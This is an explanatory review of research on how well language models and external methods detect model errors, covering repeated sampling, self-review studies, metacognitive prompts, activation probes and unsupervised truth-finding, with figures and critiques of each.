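These methods are worst at detecting errors that a model makes every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that language models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, and that existing techniques for reducing hallucinations have limited effect on these errors. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, ten samples will all agree on it about 90% of the time. When they do, semantic entropy is 0 and a vote is unanimous.

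*HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations caused by missing knowledge from those that occur even though the model has the knowledge. To find the second kind, it first confirms that a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, then rewords the question and looks for wrong answers. Such an error can be stable under one wording and disappear under another, so comparing answers across paraphrases may catch it. But if the model has learned a false fact, all the paraphrases are likely to produce the same wrong answer.

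Liu and colleagues cite work showing that reasoning models also hallucinate with high confidence, and that flawed reflection can reinforce their errors. Tests of semantic entropy on 2023 models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on 2026 models. If longer reasoning mostly removes mistakes that vary between samples, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be repeated across samples. Checking for agreement will then detect a smaller share of all errors, even as accuracy improves.

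### How much diversity helps

Taking more samples from one model reduces the effect of random variation in its reasoning but doesn't change its knowledge. Rewording the question can also expose errors that depend on the wording. But if a model misunderstands a question and then paraphrases it, all its paraphrases may contain the misunderstanding. Knight and Leveson describe a similar limit in an earlier experiment, in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. Knight and Leveson considered the independence to be "syntactic only" because one person had written all three specifications.

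Using a different model helps less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the analysis predicts about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The two best models from rival companies may therefore differ less in their wrong answers than two average models from the same company, though they will also make fewer errors in total. Choosing a weaker model for its different mistakes can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that a vote among several models performed much worse than repeated sampling from one.

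Diversity also helps more when a system treats disagreement as an alarm and doesn't have to decide which answer is right. The Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. In Gothenburg, a railway control system turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. These systems don't need a majority vote, but they do need a safe state to fall back on, and they can't respond to an error that both programs make.

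A second check can detect shared errors only if it uses different evidence or a different method. A calculator will catch an arithmetic mistake that a model makes in every sample. Detecting an old address in the customer record requires a source that doesn't copy from that record, such as the pharmacy's own website.

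## Language models asked to find their own errors

Comparing several answers exposes only the errors that vary between them. An engineer can also ask a language model to check its own answer for mistakes. In principle, this could catch an error the model makes every time, because checking an argument is a different task from producing one.

The basic procedure uses three prompts. The model first answers a question, then reviews its answer and describes any problems, and finally answers again in light of the review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this "intrinsic self-correction" when the model gets no help from people, tools or an answer key.

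### When the experimenter reveals which answers are wrong

Several early studies reported that review made models much more accurate. Huang and colleagues found that some of the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model gave the right answer, so the model had no chance to spoil it, and every further request for a review meant that the last answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways, with at most two rounds of review:

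| Model and question set | First answer | Reviews stop at the right answer | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so it helps a great deal to learn from the answer key that an answer is wrong. Guessing among the other four options will then find the right one within two guesses half of the time. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong, so two guesses at each of those would have raised its score to 87.9%. The model's reviews of its own answers added less than two points to that.

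When GPT-3.5 checked its answers to GSM8K problems without the answer key, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Its accuracy fell far more on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options are often relevant to the question, and asking the model to look for problems makes it more likely to switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each dataset, so its two-point fall on CommonSenseQA could be chance, but no model they tested improved on either dataset.

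These results are less surprising given how much a review has to achieve. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × s.

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil before it lowers overall accuracy. GPT-4 gets 95.5% of GSM8K problems right, so even a review that fixed every wrong answer would lower its accuracy if it spoiled more than about one right answer in 21.

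An unfair comparison can also make reviews look useful. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers to GSM8K problems scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, but a simple vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. Once Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task and the reviewed ones scored 75.1%.

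### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it could not find it or because it could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Bias toward its own answers can't explain this result, because GPT-4 was reading another model's work.

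Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. The model rewrote that step and continued from there, which fixed 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%. Knowing the location therefore helped considerably, but a sizeable share of the corrections came from just trying again.

Even when errors were located perfectly, repairing them spoiled some right answers, because a right answer can rest on a faulty step. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, rewriting the faulty step fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. By the formula above, this procedure would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 87%. However, the 6.7% figure is uncertain because it represents only 3 of 45 solutions.

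When the models judged each step separately, and especially when they wrote out their reasoning about each one, they also wrongly flagged more of the sound solutions. A model with an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step will flag 46% of sound twelve-step solutions. *Locating* errors seems to have stayed difficult after 2023. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports the same weakness even when models can see a reference solution.

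### Planning problems that a short program can check

Many researchers expected self-review to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a program can check whether a delivery plan meets its deadlines by adding up travel times, which is easier than producing the plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object that this reasoning applies to algorithms, and a language model may not be running one. If the model mostly recalls patterns from its training data, an answer that is easy to check by calculation may not be easy for the model to check.

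In one study, GPT-4 solved three kinds of problem and criticised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. One was graph colouring, where each point in a network must be given a colour so that no two connected points match. A program can check a colouring with a single loop over the connections. GPT-4 rejected valid solutions so often that reviewing made the results worse on almost all the problem types. Reviewing would have helped slightly if GPT-4 had rejected wrong solutions more often than right ones, each new attempt had been as good as the first, and the loop had always returned an answer. So either GPT-4 rejected right solutions at least as often as wrong ones, or the growing history of attempts and criticisms made its later solutions worse, or both.

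Replacing GPT-4's reviews with a reliable checking program produced large gains. Most of these remained when the program gave no feedback and just resent the original problem until GPT-4 solved it. This would be expected if the gains came mostly from retrying until the checker found a correct answer. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, and a reliable checker will identify that success, so detailed criticism can add little.

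### The same mistake in the user's words and in the model's

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the right final answer.

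Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (score with the mistake in the model's reply) / (score with the mistake in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 40% of the same mistakes in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, with some mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1 and some taken from real language model errors. Two commercial models that allow mistakes to be inserted into their replies also had the blind spot, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%.

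Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People prefer polished answers and write their examples accordingly, so the median response in typical collections of example conversations contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematics even though more than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so it seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering.

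These effects are impressive, but the experiment can't establish that models are reluctant to doubt their own work, as the term "blind spot" suggests. The two conditions differ both in who wrote the mistake and in whether the model starts a new reply. A model answering a user has to write something, which gives it a chance to work out the sum, while a model continuing its own reply after "The answer is 3" can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation.

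The 64.5% also does not estimate how often models overlook mistakes in normal use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but the rest may include many errors they could not have recognised wherever they appeared. And since Tsui added "Wait" after mistakes, the 89.3% does not measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer.

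### What reinforcement learning changed

Developers usually train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems with known answers and reinforcing the chains of thought that reach the correct answer. A chain that contains an error and then corrects it earns the same reward as one with no errors, so the model can learn to backtrack without anyone writing examples of backtracking. Tsui found a median of 170 correction words per example in one large collection of text from reasoning models. Smaller models can then learn to backtrack by imitating such text.

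In Tsui's measurements, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of the mistakes placed in its replies, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.8%. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a chain of thought, recovered from 89.4% with one and 4.5% without. Adding "Wait" raised the lower figure to 79.3%. The model therefore already had much of the ability to correct mistakes, and the reasoning mode made it use that ability. Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not establish limits on reasoning models.

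Judging a reasoning model's rechecks requires counting how often the model fixes a wrong answer, confirms a wrong answer or abandons a right one. Tsui's test does not measure how often models abandon right answers, because every item starts with a mistake. On mathematics problems with mistakes from real model output, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered in 65.6% of cases, so about a third of its final answers were still wrong.

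The survey by Liu and colleagues collects some evidence on the other outcomes. One study it cites finds that small reasoning models can correct some of their mistakes while reflecting but struggle to avoid adding new ones. Another finds that reflection often barely changes a model's confidence, which is odd if reflection really tests the answer. A third stopped chains of thought early when signs of reflection suggested that the reasoning was already sufficient. This shortened them by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy, which means that much of the omitted text, including rechecks, can't have been changing the answer. None of these studies reports how often models abandon right answers after rechecking them. A model can also switch back and forth between two answers, a failure known as answer thrashing.

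Recovery also seems to depend on the type of error. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite work on a "prefix dominance trap", in which models that start with a poor strategy lose nearly 20% in accuracy and almost never recover. This need not conflict with Tsui's high recovery rates, since a model that gets a sum wrong in an otherwise sound solution only has to redo the sum. A poor strategy affects every later step, and each step may look fine when the model checks it against the one before.

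Even a model that often writes "Wait" and rechecks its work may not keep track of its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own chains of thought. Length is about the simplest thing a monitor could track, and an external program can count the words exactly. A model that cannot detect length will have trouble deciding that it has spent too long on a problem.

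### Why a written check may not describe the computation

A language model generates "Let me check: 15 × 3 = 45, correct" the same way it generates any other text. The network may have redone the multiplication, or it may have produced the sentence because checks that follow a worked answer in its training data usually succeed. The text can be identical in both cases. Training on final answers doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the reward is the same whether or not the check had anything to do with the answer.

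Models can also be wrong about how they reached a result. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had done a simple addition and compared its explanation with the network's internal activity. The model got the sum right but described a method it had not used. The paper also cites evidence that confidence estimates computed from a model's token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words.

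Newer models may describe themselves more accurately. According to a study that Liu and colleagues cite, models such as GPT-5 can report how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. This is encouraging for explanations of choices, but it doesn't show that the same models accurately report whether they have checked a calculation.

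An inaccurate check can still be useful, because everything the model writes becomes input for the next token. Tsui's "Wait" led the model to correct its mistake, even though the experimenter had inserted the word and it expressed no doubt on the model's part. One way to test whether a written check matters is to edit it and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after someone changes "correct" to "incorrect", the check probably played no part in it. If the answer changes, the text influenced the model, but it may still be a poor description of what the network computed.

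### Prompts modelled on human metacognition

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, tried to improve self-checking with a procedure based on the psychologist Ann Brown's division of self-regulation into planning, monitoring and evaluation. They prompted models to outline an approach, check their reasoning for errors as they work, and compare the result with the original requirements. They tested this on Llama-3-8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, with problems in mathematics, programming, error correction and resistance to common misconceptions.

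The main claim is a threefold increase in successful self-correction. Volunteers compared Qwen3-8B's responses to 580 problems under the structured prompt with its responses under simpler prompts, and recorded what happened after each mistake:

| After a mistake, the response | Structured prompt (24 mistakes) | Simpler prompts (43 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Said explicitly that something might be wrong | 15 (62.5%) | 22 (51.2%) |
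| Identified the mistake | 14 (58.3%) | 12 (27.9%) |
| Attempted a fix | 13 (54.2%) | 20 (46.5%) |
| Improved the answer | 12 (50.0%) | 7 (16.3%) |

Of the steps that lead to an improved answer, diagnosis differs most between the prompts. Under the simpler prompts, the model often suspected a problem and tried to fix it without knowing what it was. This fits Tyen and colleagues' view that finding mistakes is the main obstacle. But the samples are small. With 12 successes out of 24 against 7 out of 43, the true increase could be anywhere from 1.4 to nearly 7 times, by a standard approximation. The advantage over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting alone, where the model improved 3 of 12 answers, could easily be due to chance.

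The judging has a weakness too. The volunteers didn't know which prompt had produced which response, but a response divided into planning, monitoring and evaluation phases is easy to recognise and may look more self-aware than it is. Overall accuracy avoids this problem, and the structured prompt helped it much less. Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% on GSM8K with either the plain or the structured prompt. Its error-correction score rose from 79.0% to 82.6%, the same as with an older metacognitive prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the structured prompt lowered the GSM8K score from 80.7% to 69.6%. It raised the error-correction score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but plain chain-of-thought prompting reached 75.0%.

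Elenjical and colleagues also tested a version in which the model first classified each question as needing fast or slow treatment and used the full procedure only for the slow ones. Llama's error-correction score fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because the model classified short but tricky questions as easy. The model did not review its answers to fast questions, so any hard question it misclassified skipped the checks it needed.

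Oh's design relies on a similar judgment but lets the model revise it. It follows John Flavell's account of metacognition, which Oh and Gobet had turned into an algorithm but not tested. Llama-3.1-8B first rates the difficulty of a problem from 0 to 1 and chooses one of 20 strategies. Harder problems get a higher token limit and a higher temperature, so a rating of 0.5 allows 600 tokens at a temperature of 0.4. The model then scores its solution for coherence, plausibility, consistency and progress towards the goal. If the average is below 0.85, it starts again with a new difficulty rating, for up to three cycles.

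On 659 GSM8K problems, this design scored 75.4%, compared with 68.4% and 67.1% for two methods that generate an answer first and check it afterwards. Oh interprets this as evidence that assessing a problem in advance improves first attempts. However, the experiment did not test the model simply answering once. Elenjical and colleagues report 80.7% for the slightly older Llama-3-8B with a plain prompt. The comparison is rough because the prompts and problem samples differ, but Oh's design may only have lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did. Some of its advantage over them could also come from its list of strategies, which GPT-4 produced.

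Both experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models of 2026. Liu and colleagues cite a suggestion that reasoning models below about 7 to 9 billion parameters become confused when asked to reflect, which puts these models near the size at which the effect may reverse. Factors other than size also matter, since the same prompt hurt Llama's performance on GSM8K but didn't affect Qwen's, a difference attributed to Qwen's training in reasoning. Elenjical and colleagues, who make that attribution, also cut off all responses at 2,048 tokens. This is short for a reasoning model on hard problems and may explain why Qwen solved only about 5% of competition mathematics problems under every prompt.

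### Should developers train models to check more?

The best argument for training metacognitive skills is that models have abilities they don't use. In Tsui's experiments, a few thousand examples, or one extra word, made a model correct mistakes that it could already recognise. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which training a model to verify its own work also improved its reasoning. If this holds for larger models and other tasks, improving self-checking could take little effort.

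There is also evidence that review can strengthen a mistake. Tsui cites work on "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a false claim and then produces text that supports it. Liu and colleagues describe how flawed reflections can reinforce a reasoning model's errors. They also describe a study of digit-manipulation tasks in which long chains of thought improved models' answers but made it harder for the models to judge whether those answers were right. A user who sees a model confirm a wrong answer three times may trust it more than if the model had never checked it.

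Both bodies of evidence make sense if training can improve both a model's habit of checking, which is a form of control, and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which depends on monitoring. The habit helps when a model overlooks mistakes it could easily recognise. When it can't tell the difference, more checking only leads it to confirm wrong answers and change right ones. Training against known answers should improve both the habit and the ability in mathematics and programming, where developers have plenty of problems with reliable solutions. It is less clear that this training will help a model recognise a false belief about a pharmacy's address, because the check draws on the same belief.

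### Noticing a mistake or solving the problem again

All these experiments leave it unclear why a model changes its answer. Suppose a model answers 40, reviews its work and changes the answer to 25. It may have noticed a faulty step, or it may have solved the problem again, got a different result and described the first one as a mistake. Solving the problem again is the same as sampling another answer, so it has the same limits as checking whether answers agree.

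Several results suggest that much of the benefit of asking a model to find its errors comes from solving the problem again. Rewriting a random step fixed up to 22% of PaLM 2's wrong answers, and GPT-4 kept most of its gains when a checking program only repeated the problem. Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a vote over the same number of answers. In Tsui's experiment, a model can correct the user's mistake by working out the answer without reading the mistake.

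In one condition, Tyen and colleagues required GPT-4 to name the first faulty step without writing anything beforehand, and it was right 39.8% of the time. This restriction does only a little to rule out the possibility that the model solved part of the problem again, because a network can do some calculation internally before it produces its first token.

A more informative test would use problems on which fresh attempts almost always produce the same wrong answer. If a model flagged those answers more often than right answers it produced just as consistently, solving the problem again would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the model would have to be responding to something in the reasoning itself. If it flagged both equally often, its reviews would not help detect these errors, which repeated sampling also misses.

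## Reading signs of error from a model's internal activations

Repeated sampling and written reviews provide little evidence of error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because a confident wrong answer can read just like a confident right one. The model's activations may still differ between the two, and researchers have trained probes to detect such differences.

### How to build a probe for wrong answers

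A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, each list has 5,376 numbers. For each answer that they have labelled right or wrong, researchers record the list at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. If h is that list, a linear probe computes

p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

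The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight in w and adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and b = −1, the sum would be 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the estimated probability of an error would be about 73%. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

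as small as possible over all the labelled answers, where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

A good fit alone doesn't show that a probe can detect errors, because a linear formula with 5,376 weights can almost always separate 1,000 answers perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on questions it has not seen. Using a different kind of question is a stricter test.

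Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of task, but the estimates were less well calibrated. Because the model makes the estimate before answering, it can reflect only the question and what the model knows about it. Most later probes read the activations after an answer, which could also contain signs of the error itself.

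### Probes on reasoning models

Because reasoning models backtrack, a single chain of thought can contain many answers to probe. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split chains at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used a second language model to extract the intermediate answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. Probes predicted whether each answer was right from the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of that part. The probes could include an extra layer, but many of the best ones were linear.

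The study covered six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the competition problems in MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The highest scores, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but that test contained only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

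The same method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on long chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens the signal.

They also used the probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning. On MATH, the model scored 88.6% when it finished its reasoning. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right gave 88.2% and saved about 24% of the tokens. Raising the threshold to 90% kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19%. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate. Much of the model's rechecking on these problems was therefore unnecessary, and a very small classifier could identify where to cut it.

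### A judgment formed before anyone asks for it

Short factual questions involve no chain of thought, so a model has no steps to reread when it reviews its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and recorded each answer with the model's stated confidence. They then showed Gemma each answer, asked it to judge the answer with one letter (Y for correct, N for incorrect), and asked the question again. Gemma marked 32% of its wrong answers as incorrect (the hit rate), along with 2% of its right ones (the false-alarm rate). Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

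The linear probe read the activations at the line break immediately after the answer. A token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so by then the network had processed the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict. Even so, the probe at layer 30 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Gemma's judgment was mostly complete before the request, so the model probably did not work out the question again when asked for a verdict.

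The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer, not how well it detects errors, and Gemma marks two thirds of its wrong answers as correct. The probe's score correlated 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal used to choose the answer, while in a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer afterwards. They argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because a model that always picks the most probable answer is by definition most confident in that answer. This goes too far, because the most probable answer can still have a low probability. If a model picks an answer with a probability of 30% because no alternative exceeds 10%, that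 low probability is good reason to doubt the answer. In their data, the probabilities of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.74).

The results for wrong answers alone are better evidence of a second signal. Token probabilities barely predicted which mistakes Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of about 0.5, while its stated confidence reached more than 0.7 and the probe 0.958. Something other than fluency therefore affected whether Gemma rejected an answer.

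The most novel claim is that the activations also indicate whether the model can fix an error. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while all the outward signals together, including stated confidence, scored 0.475, no better than guessing. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.614 is weak enough that a system using the probe to decide which answers to retry would often choose badly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.679 and the outward signals 0.575. The probe did much better, scoring 0.862, when Gemma had to classify the logical relation between two sentences, a task with only three possible answers.

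### Checking a step by the computation behind it

These probes treat activations as a list of numbers, without accounting for how the network produced them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to use that missing information, working with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Much of the computation in each layer of this model takes place in a block whose numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers replaced each block with a transcoder, which is trained to give nearly the same output while using only a few of its many features at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as multiplication.

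For each step of reasoning, an algorithm traced the output back to the features and words that had influenced it most, and represented them as a graph. A classifier then predicted whether the step was wrong, using statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the links.

| Task | AUROC | Best competing method | Sound steps flagged when the classifier catches 95% of errors |
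|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but the last column shows that the method is far from a usable alarm. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong, so a classifier set to catch 95% of errors would raise about 400 false alarms for every error it caught. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation for routine use.

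They also found that wrong steps mostly resemble some of the right ones, while other right steps look unlike any wrong step. This suggests that such a monitor could confidently identify some steps as right but would struggle to identify any as wrong. The arrangement of the links, which distinguishes a graph from a list of activations, mattered least. Leaving out the statistics on this arrangement lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the statistics on individual features lowered it to 0.883.

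In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the second step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. The study therefore diagnosed and repaired errors as well as detecting them, but only in individual cases. The diagnosis also applies to a version of the network with transcoders inserted, which may not compute everything the way the original does.

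Ordinary probes reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56 on the same steps, far below the 0.82 that Zhang and colleagues report for GSM8K. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model trained on long chains of thought, and their probes judged complete answers, whereas those of Zhao and colleagues judged single steps. A high AUROC for one model does not show that probes work on language models in general.

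### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Researchers can also look for monitors that a model has already developed during training. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates these features and the model answers. An invented name leaves the refusal in place, so the model says it doesn't know.

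This arrangement combines monitoring and control. The familiarity features signal to the rest of the network whether the model is likely to know something about the name, and the refusal pathway controls whether the model answers.

The monitor fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Their explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model guessed even though it could not recall any of his papers.

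Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from another company. They identified separate directions in its activations for names familiar and unfamiliar to the model. According to an abstract of the work, changing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

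Recognising a name is still a poor guide to whether the model's information about it is true. The forum post describes Gemma 2 2B confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when processing Arabic text, and the familiarity mechanism operated on this false information too. A delivery agent with the same kind of monitor would probably flag an unfamiliar customer, but it would not flag a well-known pharmacy that has moved.

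Other built-in checks can be just as superficial. Kumaran and colleagues cite a study of how models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters check arithmetic. The check relied on components that compare the written digits, and it ran before the higher layers had finished the calculation. Such a check can detect that two written numbers differ, but not that both are wrong.

### Looking for truth without an answer key

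A probe trained with an answer key can learn only from questions that someone has already answered correctly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no key, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". A probe assigns each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

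[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. A direction that only detected the final word would satisfy both terms, so the researchers first subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

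*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Google DeepMind, 2023) objects that truth is only one of many properties that obey this rule. Suppose a probe ignores the answers and detects only whether the question mentions a pharmacy. If the question does, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and otherwise it does the reverse. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of a question.

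One defense of the method is that its probe is linear, so it can find only properties that the network represents linearly, which excludes most arbitrary ones. How much this helps depends on which properties remain. When the DeepMind researchers added irrelevant words or a fictional character's opinion to the questions, the method often found directions that tracked these additions instead of the truth. An opinion is especially hard to distinguish from the truth this way, because a person who believes a statement normally rejects its negation.

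Contrast-consistent search checks activations for consistency, so even if it finds exactly which statements the model represents as true, it can't show that those statements are true.

### Error or difficulty?

A probe might achieve a high AUROC by detecting only how hard a question is. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 easy questions wrong and 50 of 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.78, close to the 0.82 that Zhang and colleagues found for GSM8K, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

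Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained another probe to predict, from earlier points in the reasoning, whether the next answer would be right. After 10% of the paragraphs leading up to the answer, its accuracy was only 14 points below its peak of 79%. A probe can't detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet, so a signal this early probably reflects the problem or the approach the model has chosen. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so calling every answer right would do about as well as the probe at its best.

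The tokens saved by early stopping also don't show whether a probe detects errors or only problem difficulty. A probe that detected only difficulty could save tokens with little loss of accuracy by stopping the model at its first answer to each easy problem and letting it continue on the hard ones.

Difficulty doesn't explain other results as easily. Zhao and colleagues scored their classifier separately on arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and its advantage persisted in each group. The number of operators therefore can't account for the result, although some steps within a group are still harder than others.

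Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma three kinds of wrong answer to each of 1,929 questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. Question difficulty can't explain these differences, because the questions were the same. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84. So the signal responds to the answer, at least when the answer fits the question badly. This is weaker evidence about plausible mistakes, which a monitor most needs to catch.

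They also tried to adjust for difficulty statistically by having Gemma answer each question 20 more times and using the share of right answers to measure its knowledge. The probe still improved their predictions of which answers Gemma would change and whether its second answer would be right. But the improvement is too large to have come from the 856 changed answers alone, so it is unclear whether the weak signal about fixable errors would remain after the same adjustment.

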